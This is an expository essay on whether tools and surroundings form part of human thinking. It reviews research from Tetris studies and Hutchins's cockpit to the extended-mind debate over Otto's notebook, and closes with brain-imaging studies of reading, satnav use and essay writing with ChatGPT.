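The video game Tetris is convenient for studying what happens when people can do part of a task either in their heads or on a screen. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns each one and moves it sideways to fit it among the shapes at the bottom.

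If Tetris players chose a place for each piece before moving it, they would turn it only as often as necessary. An L-shaped piece has four orientations. If it is equally likely to start and end in any of them, the player should need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns equally often, an average of 1.5. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) found that players turned the pieces more than this. Players sometimes started turning a piece before it was fully on the screen, when they could hardly have chosen a place for it.

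Kirsh and Maglio call these extra moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. A player can rotate a piece on the screen in as little as a tenth of a second, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate that rotating it mentally takes about a second. Their estimate comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched. The times include recognising the shapes and pressing a button, so the real advantage of rotating on screen is probably smaller.

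Two of their other findings are harder to explain as indecision. Early in its fall, part of a piece is still hidden above the screen, and turning it reveals the rest sooner. Players turned pieces early more often when the visible part and its column left the shape uncertain than when the column gave the shape away, although none of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns. In about 1% of drops straight to the bottom, players first moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. When experts did this, they dropped the piece from about 20 squares up on average, compared with about 16 for their ordinary drops. The higher a piece is, the harder it is to judge by eye whether it is in the right column, so a check would be most useful before a long drop.

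Later work casts doubt on how much good players rely on such moves. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, recorded 173 games by 59 people, most of them at two tournaments. They counted every move that might have been epistemic, including moving a piece to the wall and back or turning it more than needed. By some measures, these moves became more common as beginners improved, but by every measure they were rare among the best players. In one game that scored more than a million points, the player handled 1,281 pieces, turned one too far, turned five both ways, and never used the wall to count columns.

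This version of Tetris showed each piece in full from the start, so players had no reason to turn one to reveal it. Destefano and colleagues would not have counted those turns anyway, because thinking could not have revealed the hidden part. Even so, their results make it unlikely that skilled players generally use the screen in place of imagination. People seem to use whichever is easier, and imagination can become easier with enough practice, so for some players depending on the screen may be a stage of learning.

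### A ship and a cockpit

In both Tetris and the street markets, one person does the task, but Hutchins wanted to study tasks that a group does together. His approach, distributed cognition, treats the people and their instruments as one system that processes information.

He spent months with the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Near land, up to ten people fixed the ship's position about every three minutes, as follows:

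1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look through sights at landmarks and read the direction of each from a compass scale.
2. They report the three directions by intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the reported direction. The ship must be somewhere on each line.
4. Two lines are enough to give a position, and the third is a check. If the three lines nearly meet at a point, the readings agree. If they form a large triangle, at least one of them is wrong.

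The sailors sighting the landmarks don't need to know where the ship is on the chart, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks. A complete account of what happens in the plotter's head would start with the numbers arriving over the intercom, so it wouldn't explain why they were right.

Hutchins argues that groups also have cognitive properties that one could not predict from their members. He supported this with a simulation in which several small neural networks each interpreted some evidence and could influence one another. When they influenced one another strongly from the start, they soon converged, sometimes on an interpretation that fitted the evidence badly. The networks were of the same kind however much they communicated, so the difference came from how the group was organised. This is a better argument for changing the unit of analysis than people's use of instruments,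 because studying any one network more closely would not reveal the effect.

Hutchins gives his most detailed example in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. An airliner's wings are designed for high speeds. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing. If they slow down too much before extending them, the wing may lose its lift. If they extend them too early, the air puts a heavy load on the panels. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they are different for every landing. On the MD-80, the jet that Hutchins describes, the crew handles them like this:

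| Where the speeds are | What happens | How long the information lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight display | It shows 121,600 pounds. | It changes as the aircraft burns fuel. |
| Booklet of cards | The pilot who is not flying finds the card for 122,000 pounds, with the speeds for that weight printed on it, and props it up where both pilots can see it. | Until somebody turns the page |
| Speech | That pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot who is flying repeats them. | A moment |
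| Airspeed dials | Each pilot slides four markers around the edge of a dial, to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. | Until somebody moves the markers |
| Needle and markers | Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft slows and the needle nears the marker at 227. The pilot who is flying calls out the next wing setting. | While the needle is near the marker |
| Flap handle | The other pilot moves the handle to the label with that name, and the wing changes shape. | Until the next change |

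The pilots may also remember some of the speeds themselves, but Hutchins says we can't tell how well or for how long. They don't need to remember them, because they can see whether the needle is close to a marker instead of reading the dial and comparing the number with a remembered speed.

Pilots also use the dial in a way its designers never intended. A separate orange marker shows the speed for the final approach, and its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of the right speed. Pilots must call out any larger difference, and the marker lets them check for one without subtracting.

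Hutchins concludes that the markers are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers, and that they do not improve the pilots' memories. He means that the crew create a representation, store it in the cockpit and later use it to organise what they do. Bennett and Hacker could accept this as a technical sense of "remember".

His account is a description based on an airline's operations manual, more than 100 flights as an observer, and his own training as a pilot, simplified for readers who do not fly. It shows clearly where the information is and how it moves from one place to the next. But he did not compare crews who had the markers with crews who did not, so it doesn't measure how much each aid contributes.

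### Number words and other labels

The card and the markers are useful because they keep a number the same while people attend to other things. Number words do this too. The Pirahã, a people of a few hundred in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, so researchers have studied them to learn what people can do without such words.

Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) first checked what the language's number words mean. They showed people a row of spools of thread, added or removed one spool at a time, and asked how many there were. When they started from one and added spools, people used the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" only for a single spool. When they started from ten and removed spools, some people used the same word for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few".

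The team then asked 14 Pirahã adults to match quantities of between four and ten. When the experimenter left a row of spools in view, people could put a balloon beside each one, and they almost always got the number right. When the experimenter hid the spools before they answered, or dropped nuts one by one into a can, they made errors that grew with the number. The typical error was about 15% of the total. People show this pattern when they estimate a quantity without counting.

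The Pirahã could therefore tell when two sets had exactly the same number of things, as long as both were in front of them. They found it difficult to keep an exact number in mind when the objects were out of sight. Frank and colleagues call number words a cognitive technology for keeping track of exact quantities across time and space.

Pirahã speakers differ from people in Boston in many other ways, such as having little schooling and little use for money, so the missing words might not explain their results. Frank and other colleagues (2012) therefore gave similar tasks to English speakers while they repeated a recording of speech, which made it hard to count under their breath. The English speakers also began to estimate. A task of similar difficulty that did not involve language had much less effect. This suggests that people use number words when they take in a quantity, and that learning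 the words does not permanently change how they perceive quantities. It does not mean that all arithmetic requires speech. The men with severe aphasia could still subtract, but they had written digits to look at.

In *Magic Words* (1998), the philosopher Andy Clark gives a general account of how words could help in this way, comparing language to a tool that fits the brain we already have. Brains are good at recognising patterns, and a word can turn a hard problem into one of recognising a pattern. Clark has often illustrated this with an experiment on chimpanzees who had learned to pair one plastic token with two identical objects and another with two different objects. They could later see that a pair of identical cups is like a pair of identical shoes, because both pairs are "same". Untrained chimpanzees found this very hard. Clark suggests that, even with no tokens in sight, a trained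 chimpanzee recalls the token for each pair and only has to notice that the two tokens match.

If he is right, a tool can change what someone can think in two ways. The cash register and the markers on the dial help only while they are present. Tokens and number words start as objects or sounds in the world, but people and chimpanzees can learn to manage with only a memory of them.

### The cognitivist replies

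In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to Suchman and others that a theory of symbols in the head could account for their research. A canoeist who steers by the current must still perceive it and choose a stroke, and a program can do both by processing symbols that it continually updates. They pointed to existing systems that did such things, including a van that steered itself along roads. They also rejected the claim that cognitivists had ignored the environment. Simon had written in 1969 that the complexity of an ant's path over a beach comes mainly from the complexity of the beach.

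Vera and Simon use "symbol" very broadly, for almost any pattern in a system that stands for something. Their critics complained that this definition makes it hard to imagine what would count as thinking without symbols. But work by some of the best-known situated researchers supports Vera and Simon's reply. Kirsh and Maglio first built a program that represented a Tetris piece, chose a place for it and then moved it, and they showed that people don't play like that. Their remedy was to let the parts of the program that recognise and compare shapes press the keys directly. A program with this design still processes information. Hutchins says he is applying the standard approach of cognitive science, "with little modification", to something larger than a person.

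Hutchins's work therefore supports Vera and Simon's claim that thinking is symbol processing, but undermines the assumption that it all happens inside one head. In the cockpit, much of the processing consists of people reading a symbol in one place and copying it to another. A cognitivist can easily describe each pilot's share of this, but has to include the card and the dials to explain how the wing came to have the right shape.

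John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Simon made a different objection in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996). They argued that educators had taken the studies of street sellers and shoppers to show that knowledge is tied to the setting where people learn it, and that teaching abstract principles is therefore of little use. Decades of experiments suggest that how much learning transfers from one task to another depends on how much the tasks have in common and how well people have practised. In a study from 1908, some boys learned how water bends light before they practised throwing darts at a target 12 inches under water, while others only practised. Both groups did equally well at first, but when the experimenter moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the boys who had learned the principle did much better.

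They also pointed out that even if street arithmetic doesn't help children in school, school arithmetic might still help them in a market. This was a fair point in 1996, when there was little evidence either way, but the later results from the Delhi schoolchildren are mixed. The children answered 96% of the questions about imaginary sales correctly when they had paper and plenty of time, so school arithmetic did transfer to problems about shopping. In a pretend market with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of them could give the right change. Anderson and his colleagues could say that the pupils had never practised multi-step mental arithmetic, while a situated researcher could say that they had learned to calculate with paper. These explanations are nearly the same, and the results are consistent with both.

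James Greeno, an education researcher, replied in 1997 that Anderson and his colleagues were attacking claims that situated researchers had not made. Few of them thought that knowledge could never transfer. They wanted to know which features of two settings let a person do in one what they learned to do in the other, and they expected the answer to involve the objects and people there as well as the person's memory. On this account, the two sides disagree mostly about which system to study, and the right choice may depend on the question. A teacher who wants to know why one pupil keeps carrying digits wrongly has good reason to study the pupil, while an investigator who wants to know why an aircraft approached the runway too slowly should study more than the pilots' memories.

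The studies are strong evidence that what people can work out depends on their tools, words and setting, though the size of the effect varies a great deal and practice can reduce it. This dependence, like the cashier's reliance on her pencil, doesn't show whether the tools are part of the thinking or only a cause of it.

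## Are tools and surroundings parts of thinking or only causes of it?

The best-known argument that tools can be parts of thinking comes from *The extended mind*, a short article by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). They argued that some of what people do with tools is thinking, and that some of people's beliefs are partly outside their heads. According to a footnote, Clark is listed first because he believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

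### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with Tetris, where a player can either imagine turning a piece or press a button to turn it on the screen. They then imagine a player whose brain implant turns the image as fast as the computer does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The computer does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her head. Their conclusion, known as the parity principle, is that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere.

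Clark and Chalmers then make a bolder claim about beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people believe thousands of things they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

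Clark and Chalmers think it adds a pointless step to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto inside the skin but has 51st Street written in his notebook, and so walks there instead. If the notebooks hold their beliefs, the two men believe different things although nothing inside them differs.

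Not every notebook counts. Otto's has four features that make it like a memory:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. The old school notebook where Ruth found her teacher's name would not meet the criteria, because she hardly ever opened it. Neither would most of the internet, for most people. Another person could meet them, such as a waiter who remembers which dishes a regular customer likes.

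Otto still differs from Inga in several ways, and Clark and Chalmers answer the obvious objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Otto can lose the notebook, and he can't read it in the shower. | Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep or very drunk, and she doesn't lose her beliefs then. |
| His access to the information is slow. | Someone whose brain retrieved memories slowly would still have beliefs. |
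| He has to look at the page, whereas Inga just remembers. | The robot in *The Terminator* sees stored information appear in front of its eyes. That is an odd way to remember, but it could still be remembering. |
| Nothing in the notebook is conscious. | Neither is most of what happens in the brain when someone retrieves a memory. |

### Embedded, extended and enactive views

People who agree that thinking depends on surroundings may hold one of three quite different views.

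On the embedded view, thinking happens in the head but depends heavily on surroundings. The cashier's brain does the adding, and the 1 she writes on her receipt only helps it.

On the extended view, writing the 1 and reading it back are parts of the adding. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, describes such thinking as spread over brain, body and world. He links the view to functionalism, the theory that something is a belief or a memory because of what it does, not what it is made of. The parity principle relies on something like this, because if a belief had to be made of neurons, what Otto's notebook does would be irrelevant.

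On the enactive view, thinking is something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings. In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) defend a radical version. They hold that the most basic kinds of perceiving and acting involve no mental content, meaning that nothing in the creature represents the world as being a certain way, correctly or incorrectly. They call the mind "extensive" because they think basic thinking always includes the surroundings, whereas "extended" suggests that the mind starts inside the head and only sometimes spreads beyond it.

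Only the extended and enactive views contradict the identity theory, which says that the mind is the brain. An identity theorist can accept that thinking depends on things outside the brain. A plant needs sunlight to grow, but the growing still happens in the plant. But if Otto's belief is partly ink on paper, it isn't a state of his brain, though it is still physical. It doesn't follow that all mental states extend beyond the brain. Clark and Chalmers allow that what happens inside a person may fully determine their experiences, so on their view the identity theory is false of some beliefs and some thinking but might still be true of pain.

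### Does the argument confuse causes with parts?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the most persistent critics of the extended view, deny in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* that the tools people use today are parts of their thinking. They do think it is possible for thinking to extend beyond the skull. For example, artificial cells might one day replace the light-sensitive cells in people's eyes and become part of how they see. Adams and Aizawa also accept the parity principle, which they take to mean only that being inside the head isn't what makes a process cognitive.

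Critics of the extended view accuse its supporters of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that a tool is part of a person's thinking because the person and the tool affect each other. In some thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches on the air conditioning, which cools the room and straightens the strip. The room and the strip constantly affect each other, but only the strip bends.

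Other supporters argue that the person and the tool together form a cognitive system. Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant this, because a part of a system doesn't have to do what the system does. A sound system produces sound, but its volume control doesn't. Similarly, a person with a notebook might be a system that thinks even though all the thinking happens in the person.

They are right that this kind of reasoning is invalid, and they quote several writers who seem to use it. It is less clear that Clark and Chalmers do, because their argument depends on the notebook's job, which is to store information that Otto trusts and acts on. A street lamp also affects where Otto walks, but nobody would call it his memory. Clark has replied that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does this job, and that its close connection to Otto only puts it in a position to do so. He also thinks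 it is odd to ask whether a notebook or a pencil thinks, since a single neuron doesn't think either but can be part of a brain that does.

*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects the original article with criticisms and replies. In his own reply, Menary starts with the whole activity. A person doing a sum on paper writes and reads figures according to rules she has learned, and he counts these as steps in the sum just as much as anything she does in her head. He says Adams and Aizawa instead imagine a complete thinker and then ask how her thinking could spread into an attached tool, which his account does not need to explain.

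This describes the cashier well, since writing the 1 is a step in her method. But not every step in an intelligent activity is a step in thinking. A baker who follows a recipe has to put the tin in the oven, and this is part of baking the cake, not of thinking about it. Menary needs a reason to treat the cashier's writing differently.

*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* offers another reply by questioning the distinction between causes and parts. It argues that when two things continuously influence each other, a cause can also be a part. This may be true of some systems, but a thermostat and the room also influence each other continuously, so we would still need to know which of these loops count as thinking.

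### What makes a process cognitive?

Adams and Aizawa think their opponents go wrong because they have no good account of what makes a process cognitive. Some say that thinking is information processing, but CD players also process information, as do garage doors that stop when something breaks a beam of light. Clark and Chalmers had said that the extended view was more than a new way of using words because it would change how scientists do research. Adams and Aizawa reply that redefining "cognitive" to mean "to do with birds" would also change research in cognitive science.

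They suggest two marks of the cognitive, as hypotheses rather than definitions. One is that cognitive processes use representations with underived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on other representations that already exist. The "53" in Otto's notebook means fifty-three only because people use those numerals that way. A pattern in Inga's brain presumably represents the street without anyone having agreed that it does.

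The other mark is that thinking follows distinctive laws. For instance, people who hear a list of words usually remember the first and last few better than those in the middle, but Otto can read the middle of a written list as easily as either end.

Clark has answered the point about content by noting that people also use conventional symbols in their heads. Someone might solve a logic puzzle by imagining overlapping circles, each standing for a group of things. The circles represent groups only by convention, but imagining them is surely part of her thinking. Adams and Aizawa could reply that other things in her brain have underived content, but the same is true of Otto when he reads his notebook. To exclude the notebook, they would therefore have to require underived content in every part of the process.

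It is also hard to tell what has underived content. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, points out that philosophers have no agreed theory of how such content arises, and that Adams and Aizawa admit it is unclear which objects have it. Underived content is therefore a poor test for disputed cases, though it may still mark a real difference between a brain and a page.

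Hutto and colleagues go further, arguing that if basic thinking has no content, those who place it in the head lose their main reason for doing so. That premise is very controversial, and the argument does little to show that Otto's notebook is part of his thinking, because his belief about a museum's address can be true or false and so is not basic in their sense. Hutto and colleagues also agree with their opponents that, without content, there is no obvious scientific way to say what counts as cognitive.

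The argument from laws of memory gives good reason to doubt that Otto's notebook belongs to the kind of process that memory researchers study. It works less well against the claim that the notebook holds a belief in the everyday sense, in which beliefs explain why people do things. A visitor from another planet who remembered the middle of a list perfectly would still have beliefs, so failing to behave like human memory doesn't stop the notebook from holding one.

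### Rupert's simpler explanation

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Robert Rupert (2004) argues that we don't need the extended view even if it is coherent. He takes it to be the claim that surroundings are literally parts of human thinking. The embedded view, on which surroundings only affect thinking, is compatible with every finding about how the receipt helps the cashier. The cashier writes the 1, later sees it, and what she sees affects what she writes next. If both views explain the same findings, Rupert thinks we should prefer the embedded view because it keeps psychology's usual idea of a thinker.

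That usual idea is useful because psychologists who want to know how a child learns arithmetic over several years have to study something that lasts for several years. The child lasts that long, but the system made up of the child and today's worksheet lasts about ten minutes. Wheeler (2013) favours the extended view, but he agrees in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?* that the embedded view is the default and that its opponents have the burden of proof.

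Rupert seems to have the better argument. Clark and Chalmers claimed that their explanation was simpler because it leaves out Otto's beliefs about his notebook, but we sometimes need those beliefs to explain what he does. If Otto leaves the notebook on a bus, he will go back for it because he believes it contains things he needs. Inga can't leave her memory behind, so we never have to explain her going back for it. Once we have given Otto beliefs about his notebook to explain his return for it, using them to explain his trip to the museum adds little complexity.

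He also argues that notebooks differ from memory in ways that matter to psychologists. For example, people who have learned to pair "table" with "river" find it harder to learn to pair "table" with "candle", because the old pair interferes. Otto can cross out "river" in his notebook and write "candle" with no such difficulty. Clark and Wheeler reply that the notebook only has to resemble memory in a more general way, by storing information that guides what Otto does. As Kaplan says, neither side has given an independent reason for the level of detail it chose for the comparison. That choice matters because even two people's memories differ when compared in enough detail, while a filing cabinet counts as a memory if the comparison is loose enough.

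Clark later said that the parity principle had never required tools to work like brains. He wanted readers to judge a process behind a "veil of metabolic ignorance", without knowing whether it occurs in neurons or in something else. Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, compares this to equal opportunities law, which requires employers to ignore certain facts about an applicant. An employer still needs to know what the job requires, and readers likewise still need a criterion for what counts as cognitive. Adams and Aizawa could agree to ignore what a process is made of and still reject Otto's notebook because its content is derived.

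Other defenders of the extended view, including John Sutton, no longer argue from any similarity between tools and brains. They hold that people use tools because tools do what brains do badly. A written number, for example, won't fade or change over the years as a remembered one may. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that children's brains develop in ways that complement language and other tools as the children learn to use them.

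This is a good answer to Rupert's point about interference. An engine's pistons and crankshaft do very different things, but both are parts of the engine. Still, complementing something isn't enough to be part of it. Spectacles do something that a short-sighted person's eyes can't, and an embedded theorist can call them an aid to seeing rather than part of it. Smart even says that complementary roles have no bearing on whether a process is cognitive.

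### Testing for parts by experiment

Biologists also have to separate the parts of a mechanism from the conditions it depends on, and they usually manage without arguing about what thinking is. The philosopher Carl Craver based a test on how they do it, called mutual manipulability, and Kaplan applied it to the extended mind. Something is part of the mechanism for an activity if

1. changing the part changes the activity, and
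2. starting or changing the activity changes the part.

Kaplan illustrates this with research on touch. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues applied a vibrating probe to monkeys' skin and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with the vibrations. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, and then replaced one of the vibrations with electrical pulses to these neurons. The monkeys did about as well as before. So vibrating the skin changed the neurons' activity, and changing that activity affected the monkeys' judgments. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that these neurons are part of how monkeys feel vibration.

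The test can also rule things out. When researchers doubled or halved the force of gravity on volunteers, they moved their arms differently when reaching for a target. But reaching doesn't change gravity, so gravity meets the first condition but fails the second.

A part outside the brain can pass this test. Dana Ballard and colleagues asked volunteers to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. The volunteers kept glancing back at the pattern, apparently to avoid memorising it, and took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes still. The task changed how they moved their eyes, and they did the task differently when those movements were prevented. Kaplan thinks this gives supporters of extended cognition an objective reason to count the movements as part of the cognitive process.

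The same two questions give less tidy answers for tools and for the oxygen supply:

| Possible part | Does changing it change the activity? | Does the activity change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator, when someone works out 24 × 17 | Yes. If a fault makes it add 1 to every product, the answer is 409 instead of 408. | Yes. The keys go down, and its circuits store 24, 17 and the result. |
| Otto's notebook, when he finds the museum | Yes. If it says 51st Street, he goes to the wrong street. | Partly. He opens it at the right page, but the ink doesn't change. |
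| The oxygen supply, when someone recognises an object | Partly. Cutting it off stops them, but increasing it should make little difference. | Yes. Active areas of the brain receive more blood and use more oxygen. |

The calculator passes the test easily. The notebook passes if opening it is enough of a change, or if the activity includes writing the address down. But then a guidebook that Otto borrows for five minutes also passes, because he opens it to find the address and a misprint would send him to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers did not want to count a guidebook used once as part of someone's thinking. Here the test makes it too easy for thinking to extend. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, calls this general difficulty the challenge of trivial extendedness, and concludes that the test alone cannot decide whether the extended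 view is true.

The test has the opposite problem with oxygen. Kaplan excludes the heart and lungs from object recognition because stopping them prevents it but stimulating them doesn't otherwise affect it. However, he says that passing the test is sufficient for being a part but not necessary, so failing it doesn't exclude the heart and lungs, or gravity. If he made passing necessary, he might exclude some real parts. A door won't swing properly without its hinge, and a stronger hinge doesn't make it swing any further, but the hinge is clearly part of how the door opens.

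Critics have found a deeper difficulty with the test. An ideal experiment changes one thing to see what else changes as a result. But pressing the calculator's keys is part of working out 24 × 17 on it. Researchers can't start the whole activity and then see whether the parts respond, because starting it already involves changing some of them. According to Smart, some critics have concluded that no experiment could show whether thinking has parts outside the brain. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, including Kaplan, still support the test in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022). Smart thinks there may be other ways to find the parts. Astronomers describe mechanisms in stars that they can't experiment on, and car engineers don't need an experiment to know that a piston is part of an engine.

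Even with a perfect test, someone would first have to choose which activity to test. Smart uses long multiplication as an example. If the activity is working out the product on paper, the pencil and paper are parts of it. If it is what the person does at each step, such as seeing a 7 and an 8 and deciding what to write next, all the parts may be inside her. An extended theorist will tend to choose the first activity and an embedded theorist the second. They could then get different results from the same test without disagreeing about the facts.

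They would also have to decide whose activity it was. In the navy team Hutchins studied, the sailors and their instruments work out the ship's position together. Smart argues that this process belongs to the ship as a whole, so it isn't an extension of any one sailor's thinking. Even after finding the parts of an activity, we might still disagree about whether all of it is thinking. The calculator is part of how someone gets 408, but Adams and Aizawa can say that this activity is thinking followed by button-pressing and electronics.

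### What depends on the dispute

Even on the embedded view, a purely brain-based explanation of the cashier's sum is incomplete, because it leaves out the 1 on her receipt. On the extended view, the same explanation covers only part of her thinking, just as a description of the pistons covers only part of an engine.

The answer matters a great deal to the identity theory and much less to most research. Psychologists can take away the cashier's pencil, time her and record her mistakes without deciding whether the pencil was part of her mind. Kaplan insists that the dispute isn't just about words, because cognitive science has long assumed that thinking happens in the brain. Adams and Aizawa are less confident that anyone can entirely avoid the charge of arguing about a word.

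The case for the extended view is strongest for activities such as written arithmetic, where the marks on the paper are steps in the method. It is weaker for Otto's beliefs, since his beliefs about his notebook explain what he does just as well. No one has found a principle that both sides accept for separating the parts of thinking from its causes. Supporters of the extended view have shown that being outside the skull is not by itself a good reason to exclude something, but the embedded view could still be true.

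Clark and Chalmers also thought their view had moral consequences, because interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, stealing it is more like injuring him than like ordinary theft. But someone who holds the embedded view can also think stealing it would be a terrible thing to do to him, since Otto can hardly find his way around without the notebook.

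## Can brain imaging study thinking that relies on tools and surroundings?

A scan of Otto's brain cannot, even in principle, include his notebook, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind. But researchers could film the notebook while they record his brain, and then relate what he reads to what his neurons do. The limits on this are practical, and researchers can do a good deal more of it now than when fMRI was new.

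### What the scanner excludes

A person having an fMRI scan lies on their back in a narrow, noisy tube and keeps their head still. If the head moves by a few millimetres, each voxel covers different tissue. Speaking moves the head, so conversation is difficult. The magnet rules out phones, laptops and most metal instruments. Volunteers usually look at a screen through a mirror and answer by pressing buttons.

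The pilots and sailors Hutchins studied could do almost none of their work inside an MRI scanner. Engineers have built a few tools that are safe near the magnet, including keyboards, but in most experiments participants still view a screen through a mirror and respond by pressing buttons.

### Films, walks and conversations

The easiest way to make scanning more lifelike is to replace single words and pictures with films and stories. Reza Rajimehr and colleagues (2024) analysed scans of 176 people watching an hour of film clips, and found 24 networks in the cortex. Networks specialised for things like language were more active during scenes that were easy to follow, such as a clear conversation, while activity in harder scenes shifted towards networks that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

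Films can also show how much a viewer's purpose affects brain activity. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes an experiment in which people watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles. Almost every region of the cortex shifted its responses towards whatever the person was looking for.

But a film viewer cannot ask a character a question or walk around a car to see what is behind it. Many things in a film also change together. A new face often comes with a new voice and a new room, so it is hard to tell which of them a brain region is responding to.

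Portable equipment lets people move around while their brain activity is recorded. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Muscles also produce voltages, which can mask the brain's signals in EEG, and the light used in fNIRS reaches only the outer part of the cortex. Neither method is much use for studying deep structures such as the hippocampus.

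Martin Seeber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by working with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted there. As the patients walked a route, short bursts of a slow brain rhythm divided it into straight sections, and the researchers could estimate a patient's position from the recordings. They found similar bursts when the patients only imagined the walk. The approach is limited because very few people have such implants, and all of them have a brain disorder.

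Researchers can also record two people at once. Sebastian Speer and colleagues (2024) scanned 60 pairs of people, half of them friends and half strangers, as they talked. As the conversation went on, the strangers' patterns of brain activity became more alike, while the friends' became less alike and their topics more varied. Strangers whose conversations were more like those of friends enjoyed them more.

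These conversations had set prompts and fixed turns, so nobody could interrupt. Similar brain activity in two people is weak evidence that they are influencing each other, because they are hearing the same words. Two strangers who watch the same film in different cities will also have similar brain activity. To find out what the interaction adds, researchers could compare people in a conversation with people who listen to a recording of it.

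### Reading, braille and satellite navigation

If years of using a tool have changed the brain, researchers can look for those changes afterwards without having the tool in the scanner.

Reading is the best-studied case. In people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere called the visual word form area responds strongly to written words, and its position varies little between people. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly this area responded to writing. In literate people, an area that processes speech sounds also responded more strongly to speech, and early visual areas responded more strongly to pictures. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

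Better readers had slightly weaker responses to faces in the same brain area, which suggested that part of the area had switched from processing faces to processing words. Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) found no such weakening in a large study in India.

Adults who cannot read also tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling, which might explain some of the differences. Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by scanning the same ten children repeatedly during their first year at school. The response to words appeared within months of the children starting to read.

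The word area is a good example of localisation, but nobody would have one without a writing system and somebody to teach it. A scan can show that the area responds more to Hebrew letters in one person than in another. To explain the difference, a researcher has to know that only one of them learned to read Hebrew. (On Anderson's theory of neural reuse, this is how we should expect a new skill to find a place in the brain.)

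De Wit and Matheson's review describes two other cases. Sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and practised braille intensively for five days, and tests with magnetic pulses then showed that their visual cortex contributed to their sense of touch. In another experiment, native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple sums equally well using the same numerals, but one group relied more on areas around the language regions, and the other on visual areas and areas that prepare movements. A researcher who had scanned only one group might have assumed that people in general add that way.

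Researchers have studied brain activity while people navigate with help like that of a satnav. Amir-Homayoun Javadi and colleagues (2017) gave 24 volunteers a tour of Soho in London and later scanned them as they found their way through a film of its streets. On some routes they chose the turns, and on others they followed instructions, as a driver follows a satnav. Activity in the right hippocampus changed with the number of streets they could turn into when they chose for themselves, but not when they followed instructions.

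This is fairly good evidence that the instructions had replaced some of the planning, because brain activity was no longer related to a feature of the streets that matters for choosing a route but hardly matters for following instructions. A drop in overall activity alone would have been much harder to interpret.

The experiment does not show that satnavs damage anyone's memory. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) studied that question with behavioural tests of 50 drivers. Those who had used satnavs more had worse spatial memory when navigating without them. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used satnavs most over those three years had declined most. Thirteen people is a very small sample, and a worsening sense of direction may lead drivers to use satnavs more, although the researchers found little sign of this.

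### Writing an essay with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much-publicised study, measured a drop in connectivity but had no equivalent of the streets to help interpret it. The study recorded EEG from 54 people as they wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write whole essays, 18 used a search engine, and 18 used no tools. Each person kept the same condition for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

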